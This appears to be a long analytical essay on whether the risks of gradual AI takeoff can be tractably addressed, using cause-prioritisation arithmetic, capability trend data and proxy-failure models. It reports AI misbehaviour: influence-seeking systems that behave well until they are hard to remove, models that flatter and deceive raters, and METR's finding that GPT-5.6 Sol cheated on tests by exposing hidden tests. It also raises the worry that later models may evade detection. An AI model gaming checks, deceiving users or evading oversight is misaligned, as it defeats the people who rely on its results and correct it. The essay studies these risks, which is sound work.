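# Whether the Characteristic Risks of Gradual AI Takeoff Are Tractable

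## Gradual takeoff and the failures associated with it

In writing about artificial intelligence, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, defines it in roughly this way and notes that the criteria for when a takeoff has happened are usually vague. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs as fast if they take minutes to days, moderate if they take months or years, and slow if they take decades or centuries. People who talk about a slow or gradual takeoff today mostly mean what Bostrom would have called a moderate one, a transition over years in which firms and governments put weaker systems to wide use before stronger ones arrive.

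The best-known test for distinguishing a gradual takeoff from a fast one comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). A takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. World output currently grows at around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so none of these doublings has happened yet.

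Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already change the economy enormously. He expected the step from AI that produces, say, 50% annual growth to AI that produces 100% to take years rather than months or decades. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he says the two sides disagree about what happens before anybody builds the powerful system. He thinks weaker AI will already have transformed the world by then, while people who expect a fast takeoff think it won't have. Some of them expect growth to stay near its ordinary rate until shortly before a catastrophe.

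A takeoff can count as slow under Christiano's test and still feel abrupt. Suppose AI work substitutes perfectly for human work, and AI output triples every year while human output stays flat. World output first doubles within a single year when AI output climbs from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was a little over 1% of human output. Total output grows by a factor of 1.98 over those four years, and any ordinary growth in human output would push it past two, so the takeoff counts as slow. A separate reason not to rely on output at all is that lock-in, the point after which people can no longer reverse a bad state of affairs, might come before growth speeds up.

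AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what the people it acts for want. A system is misaligned when it reliably pursues something else, even if it looks capable and cooperative.

### The failures

The stereotypical AI catastrophe, in which one system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, fits a fast takeoff. Writers on gradual takeoff worry about less dramatic failures.

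One worry is proxy optimisation. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something people value but find hard to measure. For example, a city that wants less crime might track reported crimes. If the police chief's promotion depends on that count, he can lower it by preventing burglaries or by making them harder to report. People have always gamed numbers this way, but machine learning may make the gaming far more effective because it can search an enormous space of strategies for ones that improve the number.

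Another worry is that an AI system may be influence-seeking, meaning that it tends to preserve and extend its own power whatever its nominal task. An ambitious official may similarly do honest work for as long as it gets him promoted. An automated policy adviser could do the same, giving sensible recommendations while ministers consult it on more and more questions. Nobody could infer from its good record how it would behave once it had become impractical to remove.

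Competitive delegation, handing decisions to AI because rivals who do so gain an advantage, does not require anyone to have a bad motive. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates it with a hammer factory. The owner likes her workers and has known their families for years. But when a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and AI agents that run the office, she must do the same or close, because most customers want the cheapest hammer. Once every firm has faced this choice, few people still practise the work well enough to judge how the machines do it. Somebody may still sign off on decisions, but there is no longer effective oversight, meaning supervision by people who can notice an error and change the outcome.

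The picture has two main sources. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) combined the proxy and influence-seeking stories into one account, in which society slowly loses control as it optimises what it can measure, and there may then be a sudden breakdown when influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. He presented these as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", his term for getting AI systems to try to do what people want. In early 2025, Jan Kulveit and co-authors published a paper on gradual disempowerment, their name for people losing influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces them in many small steps. According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, they claim this could happen even if developers keep AI systems from seeking power or deceiving anyone.

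If Christiano's failures follow from unsolved alignment, alignment research at least addresses their cause. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, the hammer factory would empty out even if a laboratory delivered exactly the AI each customer asked for.

### The case for optimism, and the doubt

For somebody choosing where to put the next researcher or grant, gradual takeoff has an obvious attraction. It offers time, warning and help.

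Time matters because safety work improves with feedback. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of jailbreaks, the tricks users employ to get a language model to ignore its safety rules. Today a developer finds a jailbreak and patches it in the next version. That cycle could continue in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one developers might have to fix every vulnerability before release, since the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a patch was ready. A slow takeoff also gives more warning, because weaker systems fail in smaller ways while the damage is still repairable. The weaker systems can also help. Among the reasons for not worrying about disempowerment, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that ranks global problems, lists the possibility that advanced AI will help people get through this danger if they avoid its others.

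Together, these points are an argument that an hour of work should improve safety more in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. In a slow takeoff, researchers can study a failure as it happens, test a remedy and spread it. In a fast takeoff, they must guess the problems in advance, solve them without trial runs, and hope that the solution reaches the one project that matters. Somebody who thinks both are possible should therefore lean towards preparing for a slow takeoff.

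A gradual takeoff gives everyone more time to work on the problems, including thousands of people who will join later with better information and tools. That makes the problems more likely to be solved, but we can't infer much from this about how much one extra researcher contributes, and the extra time could even reduce that contribution. So the claim that a gradual takeoff gives each researcher more leverage needs a separate argument from the claim that it is safer.

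Early signs of danger in a gradual takeoff may be hard to recognise. In the sequence that 80,000 Hours describes, the first firms and politicians to adopt AI do well out of it, and their success persuades competitors to follow. Signs of trouble appear later, when boards and officials already depend on systems they can't easily overrule. Christiano has a different concern. He thinks a serious response may have to wait for a clear warning shot, and that if people are good at catching small failures early, there may be no medium-sized ones. He also points out that automated defences against influence-seeking would be subject to the same pressures as the systems they police.

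None of this makes fast takeoff preferable. Christiano says these problems are worse when progress is relatively fast, and that he is frightened even with several years to work in. But he also writes that the basic problems would be much the same in a fast takeoff, only inside an AI laboratory rather than across the world. This counts against the optimists, because a laboratory has managers who can halt a project, while a slow takeoff allows more time but spreads the problem over thousands of firms, ministries and armies, none of which is in charge of it.

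The doubt about whether more work would help stems from the hammer factory's coordination problem, where each party does best by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. The owner can't solve it by behaving well, because a competitor would take her customers. Her software supplier can't solve it by making a better-aligned robot, because that robot would only be easier to sell. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks robot capabilities, told CBS News that disempowerment needs "a whole-of-society approach", and that many people feel powerless for that reason. The Kulveit paper suggests that preventing disempowerment may be harder than stopping AI systems from pursuing overtly harmful goals. 80,000 Hours, which wants more people to study the problem, concedes that the best interventions are unclear and that there may be no good ones.

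These failures seem to have no owner, at least in the case of delegation. That is evidence that they have no fix, but the conclusion also requires that nobody can create an owner through a law, a treaty or an agreement among the few firms that build the most capable systems. The claim that the failures have no owner is weaker for influence-seeking systems, because somebody trained them and could, in principle, have trained them differently.

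### How fast "gradual" is in late 2026

The optimistic case depends on how many years remain and how much happens in each. Nobody can measure how many remain, but researchers have several measures of the pace, which don't quite agree.

The most widely quoted measure is the time horizon devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of software task, measured by how long the task takes a person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or roughly seventeenfold growth a year. The figure depends on the choice of tasks, and METR's earlier task set gave 109 days, or about tenfold a year, for the same period.

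Two outside checks suggest that METR's time horizon trend is real, but that equal steps on the chart are not equal gains in ability. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizon of any particular model was much less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would shift it by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

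Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before answering) appeared. Models without that ability gained 6 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The rise since 2024 fits a straight line, so released models have kept improving at roughly the same faster rate.

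The index mostly measures work whose results a computer can check. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed acceleration, and those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easy to train models by trial and error. The fourth, a test that allows models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

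In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported METR's newest tests, which included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially while judgment lags, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are uncomfortably close to the starting point of Christiano's proxy story, in which machines get good at measurable goals well before they get good at goals that are hard to measure. The results are not evidence that institutions will go wrong as a result, but the gap he assumed does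 seem to exist.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. As quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research work under human direction. Staff who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is far higher than the estimated speed-up, which is a good reason not to treat self-ratings as a measure of output.

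Epoch's straight line and METR's near-doubling contradict each other less than they seem to, because Epoch tracks released models while METR also counted unreleased ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump followed by an unchanged rate. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

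Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research work than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures only partly support him. Its November update, *Research acceleration*, estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That is fast progress, but agents that fail more than half the time on such tasks are still a long way from replacing a researcher. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not published equally detailed figures, so his argument does not cover the company where METR found the acceleration.

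Naam's reading fits the optimists' claim about time better than METR's does. On METR's reading, if the pace at Anthropic lasted and other developers matched it, a regulation that took three years to write and enforce would arrive after nearly six years' worth of progress at the old rate.

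## What makes a problem tractable

Extra years help only if people can do something useful with them. Tractability measures this as the share of a problem that people would solve by increasing the resources devoted to it by a given proportion, usually by doubling them.

The term "tractability" comes from a framework for choosing between causes, which the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving created and 80,000 Hours developed with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains that the aim is to estimate how much good one more person or dollar would do. That is hard to estimate directly, so the framework splits it into three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. Neglectedness is how few resources already go into it. The third is tractability,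 which 80,000 Hours calls solvability.

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}} \times \frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ increase in resources}} \times \frac{\%\text{ increase in resources}}{\text{extra person}}$$

When the three factors are multiplied, "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel, because each appears once on the top and once on the bottom. Suppose that solving 1% of a disease prevents 500 deaths, a 1% increase in resources solves 0.02% of it, and 50 people work on it. One more person is then a 2% increase in resources and prevents 500 × 0.02 × 2 = 20 deaths.

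The formula is true by definition because its terms cancel, but people can still fill it in badly. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out that the product equals expected value only under idealised definitions, which probably don't match how people use the factors. For example, somebody might mark a problem down as crowded because thousands of people have tried to solve it, then mark it down again as intractable for the same reason. 80,000 Hours also warns that narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones, as malaria does against global health, so a motivated person can make a cause look better by redefining it.

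80,000 Hours once scored solvability on a qualitative scale, and later redefined it as the share of the problem that doubling resources would be expected to solve. Doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and perhaps 1% where it is slow. The framework's scoring table goes down to 0.01%.

That doubling applies only to direct effort, meaning work by people trying to solve this particular problem. 80,000 Hours uses ageing as its example. Very few institutes study how to prevent its causes, and most of the progress probably comes from biomedical research in general. Doubling the tiny direct effort therefore adds little, so ageing looks both neglected and hard to solve. Something similar may be true of failing institutions. Few people work on gradual disempowerment by name, but auditors, courts, unions and competition authorities have long worked to keep powerful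 organisations answerable to people.

### What one more person adds

To use the formula, we need a rule for how progress depends on effort. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling solves the same share of the problem:

$$\text{share solved} = s \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{new resources}}{\text{old resources}}\right)$$

Here s is the problem's tractability, the share of it solved by each doubling of resources. If 100 people work on a problem with s = 1%, one more person multiplies the resources by 1.01. The base-2 logarithm of 1.01 is 0.0144, so that person solves about 0.014% of the problem. If 1,000 people work on a problem with s = 10%, one more person multiplies the resources by only 1.001, but each doubling solves ten times as much of the problem, so that person also solves about 0.014%.

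The tie holds only for small additions:

| | 100 people, s = 1% | 1,000 people, s = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 more person solves | 0.014% | 0.014% |
| 100 more people solve | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 more people solve | 3.5% | 10% |

A single researcher could reasonably pick either problem, but a government that can fund a thousand researchers should pick the more tractable one. Arguments about tractability sometimes go wrong because one person is thinking about how much one more researcher would help and another about what it would take to solve the whole problem.

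The actual distribution of people working on AI risks is similarly lopsided. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and tens on each of many other risks. Suppose 50 people work on gradual disempowerment. If it matters as much as misalignment, one more person there does as much good as one more alignment researcher even if the problem is 20 times less tractable. To rule it out on tractability, a critic therefore has to say how much less tractable it is than alignment.

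In a series of essays, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt gave two reasons to expect roughly logarithmic returns. The first applies to a single problem of unknown difficulty. Suppose a certain amount of effort would solve the problem completely and anything less would achieve nothing, but nobody knows that amount even to within a factor of ten. If it could lie anywhere between x and y, with equal chances for each doubling, then the chance of success by the time people have spent z is log(z/x) / log(y/x). For a problem that might take anything from 10 to 100,000 person-years, each doubling of effort within that range adds log 2 / log 10,000, or about 7.5 percentage points, to the chance of success. So when we don't know how hard a problem is, we should expect its tractability to be somewhere near 10%.

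The other reason applies to a field with many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt assumes that their difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude and that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. People mostly solve the easy ones early, so each further batch of similar value takes several times as many resources as the last. This is consistent with Cotton-Barratt's observation that the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has grown roughly linearly while resources for drug research have grown exponentially, although there may be other explanations.

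He also expects the rule to fail at the beginning and end of a field, and work on gradual disempowerment is now at the beginning. Early returns may be higher than logarithmic because nobody has done the easiest useful work yet. But in *A cause can be too neglected*, Šimčikas (2020) describes finding animal welfare causes, such as baitfish, that seemingly nobody worked on, and deciding that this was a disadvantage as well as an advantage because new causes have set-up costs. I don't think anyone knows which effect is larger for a field of a few dozen people.

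### Four ways a problem can resist work

A problem can have a low value of s for several reasons. There may be no known method for solving it, or there may be a method that nobody has an incentive to use. There may be no way to measure progress, so people can't tell good work from bad. The obvious remedies may also backfire. Developing a vaccine and reducing political corruption are useful test cases because they differ on all four.

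The usual obstacle to making a vaccine is the lack of a method. Decades of well-funded research have not produced a licensed HIV vaccine. Incentives can also be poor, since firms gain little by inventing vaccines for people who can't pay, but a government can fix that by promising to buy the doses. Progress is easy to measure, because a trial compares infections among people who got the vaccine and people who got a placebo. Vaccines sometimes backfire. In the 1960s an experimental vaccine against RSV, a common lung infection, made infants sicker when they later caught the virus. But the trials exposed the harm, and other researchers eventually made RSV vaccines that work.

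People know many ways to reduce corruption, including independent audits, open tenders and prosecutors whom ministers can't dismiss. But the officials who would have to adopt them are often the ones taking the bribes, and an honest official in a corrupt office gives up income without making the office honest. Corruption is also hard to measure because bribes are secret, so a rise in convictions might mean more corruption or better policing. And remedies backfire in ways that no trial would catch in time. A new anti-corruption agency can be used to attack the opposition, and an extra approval step gives one more official a chance to demand a bribe.

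The effect of doubling resources depends on which resource is doubled. Doubling the number of scientists is sensible when nobody knows how to make a vaccine, but doubling the number of corruption scholars may achieve little in a country where everybody already understands how the corruption works. Countries have reduced corruption, but they did so by changing what officials stood to gain or lose, and research doesn't easily give anyone the power to make such changes.

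The failures of a gradual takeoff fall at different points between these cases. Influence-seeking systems look more like the vaccine, because developers lack a reliable method and mostly want one. But progress is much harder to measure than in a vaccine trial, because a good record proves little, as with the automated policy adviser. With proxies, the problem is bad measurement itself. Competitive delegation is most like the corruption case. The owner of the hammer factory knows how to keep her workers, and a rule requiring her to keep a human in charge might only lead her to hire someone to sign whatever the machines produce.

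### When effort achieves nothing until it succeeds

For some problems, partial progress is worth something. *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* uses the example of cash transfers to very poor people, where each 1% of progress is worth about as much as the last. Half a railway is worth almost nothing, although engineers know roughly what the whole will cost. Half a mathematical proof is also worth almost nothing, and nobody knows in advance how much work the whole proof will take. Fermat could not have known that his last theorem would take more than three centuries to prove.

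Progress on these threshold problems has to be measured differently, because a contribution usually has no effect but occasionally decides the outcome. The standard method is to multiply the value of success by the change in its probability. 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a guaranteed 10% reduction in it. A campaign that raises a law's chance of passing from 20% to 21% is worth 1% of the law's value, even though the campaigners will probably never know whether they made the difference.

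People can easily overestimate that change in probability by treating a best guess of a problem's difficulty as exact. Suppose the world will spend 1,000 person-years on a problem, and a group that could add another 500 has a best guess that it takes 1,200. If that guess were exact, the group's effort would decide whether the problem gets solved. But if the difficulty could be anything from 100 to 10,000 person-years, the chance that it lies between 1,000 and 1,500 is log 1.5 / log 100, or about 9%. If it could be anything from 10 to 100,000, the chance is about 4%. *beware point estimates* recommends "moderate fatalism", in which people accept that they probably won't make the difference and work on the problem anyway if the stakes are high enough.

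In some threshold problems, success depends on how many parties join. Suppose ten firms make hammers and consider a pact to keep enough skilled workers to check the machines. The pact holds if at least eight sign. If fewer sign, customers drift to the cheaper firms and the pact collapses, so seven signatures achieve no more than none. If each firm independently has a 50% chance of signing, the pact succeeds about 5.5% of the time. Persuading one firm to sign for certain raises this to 9.0%, a gain of 3.5 percentage points.

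If each firm's chance of signing is instead 20%, the pact succeeds 0.008% of the time, and the same campaigner raises this to 0.031%, a gain of about 0.02 percentage points. If the pact would be worth $100 million, winning over one firm is worth about $3.5 million when the others are wavering and about $24,000 when they are mostly unwilling. The campaigner does the same work in both cases, but it is worth about 150 times less in the second because the other nine firms are less likely to sign.

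Real firms don't decide independently. A firm that sees its rivals sign may become more willing to sign, which makes early recruits more valuable than in this example, or less willing, because it sees a chance to undercut them. Game theory studies how the payoffs determine which happens.

### How much can tractability vary?

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, argues that people are too quick to call one problem hundreds of times less tractable than another. Take a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. If returns are logarithmic, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in principle are more tractable than this. He would give humanity much more than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis with a thousand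 times the resources. One doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but such opportunities are rare, at least for problems that are also large and neglected. So most problems worth considering lie within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction, a 100-fold range compared with the 10,000-fold range in 80,000 Hours' scoring table.

Kwa allows exceptions for problems that are impossible, have returns far from logarithmic, or, like teleportation, lack any plan for solving them.

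The argument holds up well for problems that are solved once effort passes an unknown threshold. In Cotton-Barratt's model, uncertainty about the difficulty would have to span thirty orders of magnitude for a doubling of effort to have only a 1% chance of solving the problem, and nobody is that uncertain. A very low estimate must therefore come from a specific belief, such as that the problem is probably impossible or that success is far off.

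I don't think it covers thresholds of participation. The 150-fold gap in the hammer example came from changing only how willing the other firms were. Logarithmic returns are a sensible guess when we know nothing about a problem's structure, but with a coordination problem we usually know something. We may know that a treaty is worthless without two particular governments, and that neither wants it. Doubling the number of advocates from ten to twenty then does almost nothing, much as doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have vaccinated the world against Covid-19.

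Kwa's defenders can fairly reply that early work can attract later work. The tenth advocate may recruit the next hundred, or draft the text that ministers use after a scandal changes their minds. Cotton-Barratt suggests that political lobbying may fit his model of problems of unknown difficulty. That seems right when nobody can tell how close a government is to agreeing, but it is less convincing when the parties' reasons for refusing are plain and will grow stronger as AI improves, as the reasons for competitive delegation probably will.

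### How 80,000 Hours rates gradual disempowerment

80,000 Hours (2025) labels the depth of its April profile of gradual disempowerment "exploratory" and gives no figure for solvability. The profile includes the objection that "there just aren't good solutions". 80,000 Hours guesses that research to understand the problem better is the most useful work now, and that policy jobs will become important later if that research finds something to implement.

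80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) listed gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities", issues it described as more speculative for now but potentially critical as AI develops. A year later, 80,000 Hours still listed it there, alongside the moral status of digital minds, and listed power-seeking AI systems and extreme concentration of power among the "core problems".

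This rating is cautious but not low. One of 80,000 Hours' rules of thumb for judging solvability is whether rigorous evidence supports any cost-effective intervention, and no such evidence exists for gradual disempowerment. Another is whether there are promising ideas that people could test cheaply. There probably are, because somebody could start measuring, without waiting for a treaty, how much of a ministry's work AI does. 80,000 Hours also argues that a problem nobody has worked on may easily turn out to be more solvable than people think.

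The objection that there are no good solutions is also weaker than it seems, at least in the arithmetic. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no amount of work would help, and that if a solution exists, each doubling of the work has a 7.5% chance of solving the problem, as in Cotton-Barratt's model. Tractability is then 0.75%. One more person joining 50 others would solve an expected 0.021% of the problem, which is more than the 0.014% expected from one more person joining 1,000 others on a problem with a tractability of 10%.

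That calculation overstates the case for working on gradual disempowerment because it treats scale and tractability as unrelated. *beware point estimates* illustrates the mistake with a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000 and is almost impossible, and the other pays $1 and is trivial. An attempt is worth less than $1, because the large prize is almost impossible to win. Multiplying the average prize (about $500) by the average chance of success (about 50%) misses this and gives a value of about $250.

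Gradual disempowerment may follow the same pattern. If competition is mild, institutions can probably adjust, much of the work will get done without an extra researcher, and the loss would have been modest anyway. If competition is fierce enough to push people out of every important decision, the stakes are enormous, but firms and governments will also have the strongest reasons to ignore researchers' recommendations. An extra researcher can matter much only if there is a middle case, in which the danger is serious and some firms or governments would still act on a good proposal.

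## Institutions that optimise for proxies

Proxy optimisation is the most familiar of the failures associated with gradual takeoff, because schools, police forces and companies already suffer from it. In Part I of *What failure looks like*, Christiano claims that AI will make it much worse, and eventually too bad to repair. He tells this as a story, but the argument comes down to four premises:

1. People find it easier to pursue goals they can measure quickly than goals they can't.
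2. Machine learning widens that gap.
3. Institutions will point machine learning at proxies, and the harder it optimises them, the further they will come apart from what people wanted.
4. People will repair the proxies for a while, but eventually they will have to find the repairs by trial and error against some other measurable target, and the repairs will go wrong in the same way.

If all four are true, human intentions have less and less effect on where society goes. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while. For this argument, he assumes that nobody has solved intent alignment.

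### Why proxies come apart

A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that work. A friend who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would make the country better can't learn by trial and error, because the answer will take years and may never be clear, so the friend has to understand politics. Machine learning is a great help to the campaigner but much less useful to the friend.

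Developers also train models on human judgements, which extends machine learning to goals that nobody can count. For example, a model could be trained to be a good friend to Bob using people's ratings of its advice. But those ratings measure whether people like the advice. The philosopher Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that models trained this way flatter and deceive users because users like it.

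Christiano's examples of proxies that diverge from the goals they stand for include profit and crime statistics. Profit is a decent proxy for serving customers as long as the easiest way to earn it is to make something they want. He expects that, with enough optimisation, firms would earn it mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces would eventually reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain.

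Something milder has already happened without AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that influences officers' promotion and pay. He says it made cities much safer at first, but officers later left crimes unrecorded and targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that crime was really down about 40%. These figures are rough, since Clarke took them from a podcast. Even by the officers' estimate, crime had fallen a lot, so the reported figures exaggerated a real improvement.

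### A model of proxy failure

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this pattern mathematically. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so nobody can raise all the attributes indefinitely. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine raises the proxy as far as it can.

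Suppose a police force splits 10 units of staff time between work that shows up in crime statistics (m) and work that doesn't, such as earning people's trust (u). The value of the split is √m + √u, so each extra unit of either kind of work adds less than the one before.

| | m | u | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 4 units idle | 2 | 4 | 3.41 |
| Idle units go to measured work | 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
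| Best possible split | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Nearly everything goes to measured work | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Everything goes to measured work | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A chief who maximises m raises value a lot at first by putting idle staff to work. After that he can raise m only by taking time from u, and value falls. Value drops below its starting level only when u is under about 0.07. The exact threshold depends on the square roots, which make the first small amount of unmeasured work very valuable. Most of the damage in this example comes from pushing the proxy to its limit.

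Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in the proxy. That would improve its score, so the optimisation would not have converged. This may be harmless if the missing attributes don't matter much.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy is harmful. For every level of value, the set of states that resources allow and that reach this level must be compact. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep trading one attribute for another forever without running out of resources or dropping below that level. If the condition holds, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push value as low as you like, provided that the missing attribute can fall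 far enough. If it doesn't hold, there is no such guarantee. They illustrate the result with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, or any other pair, total value rises, levels off and then falls.

Neth argues that the compactness condition is too weak, because it doesn't guarantee that the missing attribute can fall far enough for the theorem to hold. If the police force starts at (1, 1), with a value of 2, maximising m raises the value to 3.16, because trust can't go below zero. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every value function with a floor, and proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

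He proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds when the best achievable states keep at least one unmeasured attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, as it does in the police example. Actual Balance holds when some unmeasured attribute is above its minimum today and every state that minimises it would be worse than today. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. The police force meets this condition if it starts at (2, 4), since no split without trust is worth more than 3.16, but not if it starts at (1, 1).

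In Neth's version, the argument depends on the starting point. An institution that already does its unmeasured work reasonably well has a lot to lose from optimising for a proxy, while a police force that nobody trusts may have little to lose from chasing better numbers. His conditions are more plausible than compactness, but the result still only covers the long run. The model has one optimiser, no uncertainty and no rivals, and it doesn't specify how quickly things go wrong, so we can't use it to predict whether people would notice in time.

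### When a model games its test

If a model learns to game its training signal, the developer chose that signal and can change it. But the developer can't do much if an institution rewards the wrong result, which even a perfectly obedient model will then deliver.

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and could not get a reliable time horizon because the model cheated so often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software.

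The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the usual rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while counting the cheating as success raises GPT-5.6's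 estimate more than twentyfold.

This was a test rather than training, and METR's results don't explain why the model cheats. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can change how often it cheats. Still, a developer can work on this kind of proxy failure. OpenAI can close loopholes in its training environments, penalise cheating and watch for it in use. It also has a commercial reason to do so, since customers want software that works rather than software that merely passes its tests.

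Repairs can go wrong even here, because penalising the cheating a developer detects also rewards cheating it misses. METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI caught it. It would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR gave OpenAI credit for not training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model has less reason to hide its intentions in that reasoning if nobody scores it.

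### When a market rewards the wrong result

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the effects of training language models to win over buyers, voters and social media users. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote pairs of competing messages based on Amazon descriptions of electronics, biographies of real political candidates, and news articles. GPT-4o mini then played an audience of twenty people with different personalities, who chose between the two messages in each pair. El and Zou fine-tuned each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts.

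The trained models then competed against the originals on new material. Those trained with text feedback won on average 53.2% of contests for buyers, 54.0% for voters and 55.0% for social media users. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

El and Zou also had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. These are the shares it flagged before and after training with text feedback:

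| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts encouraging harm | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
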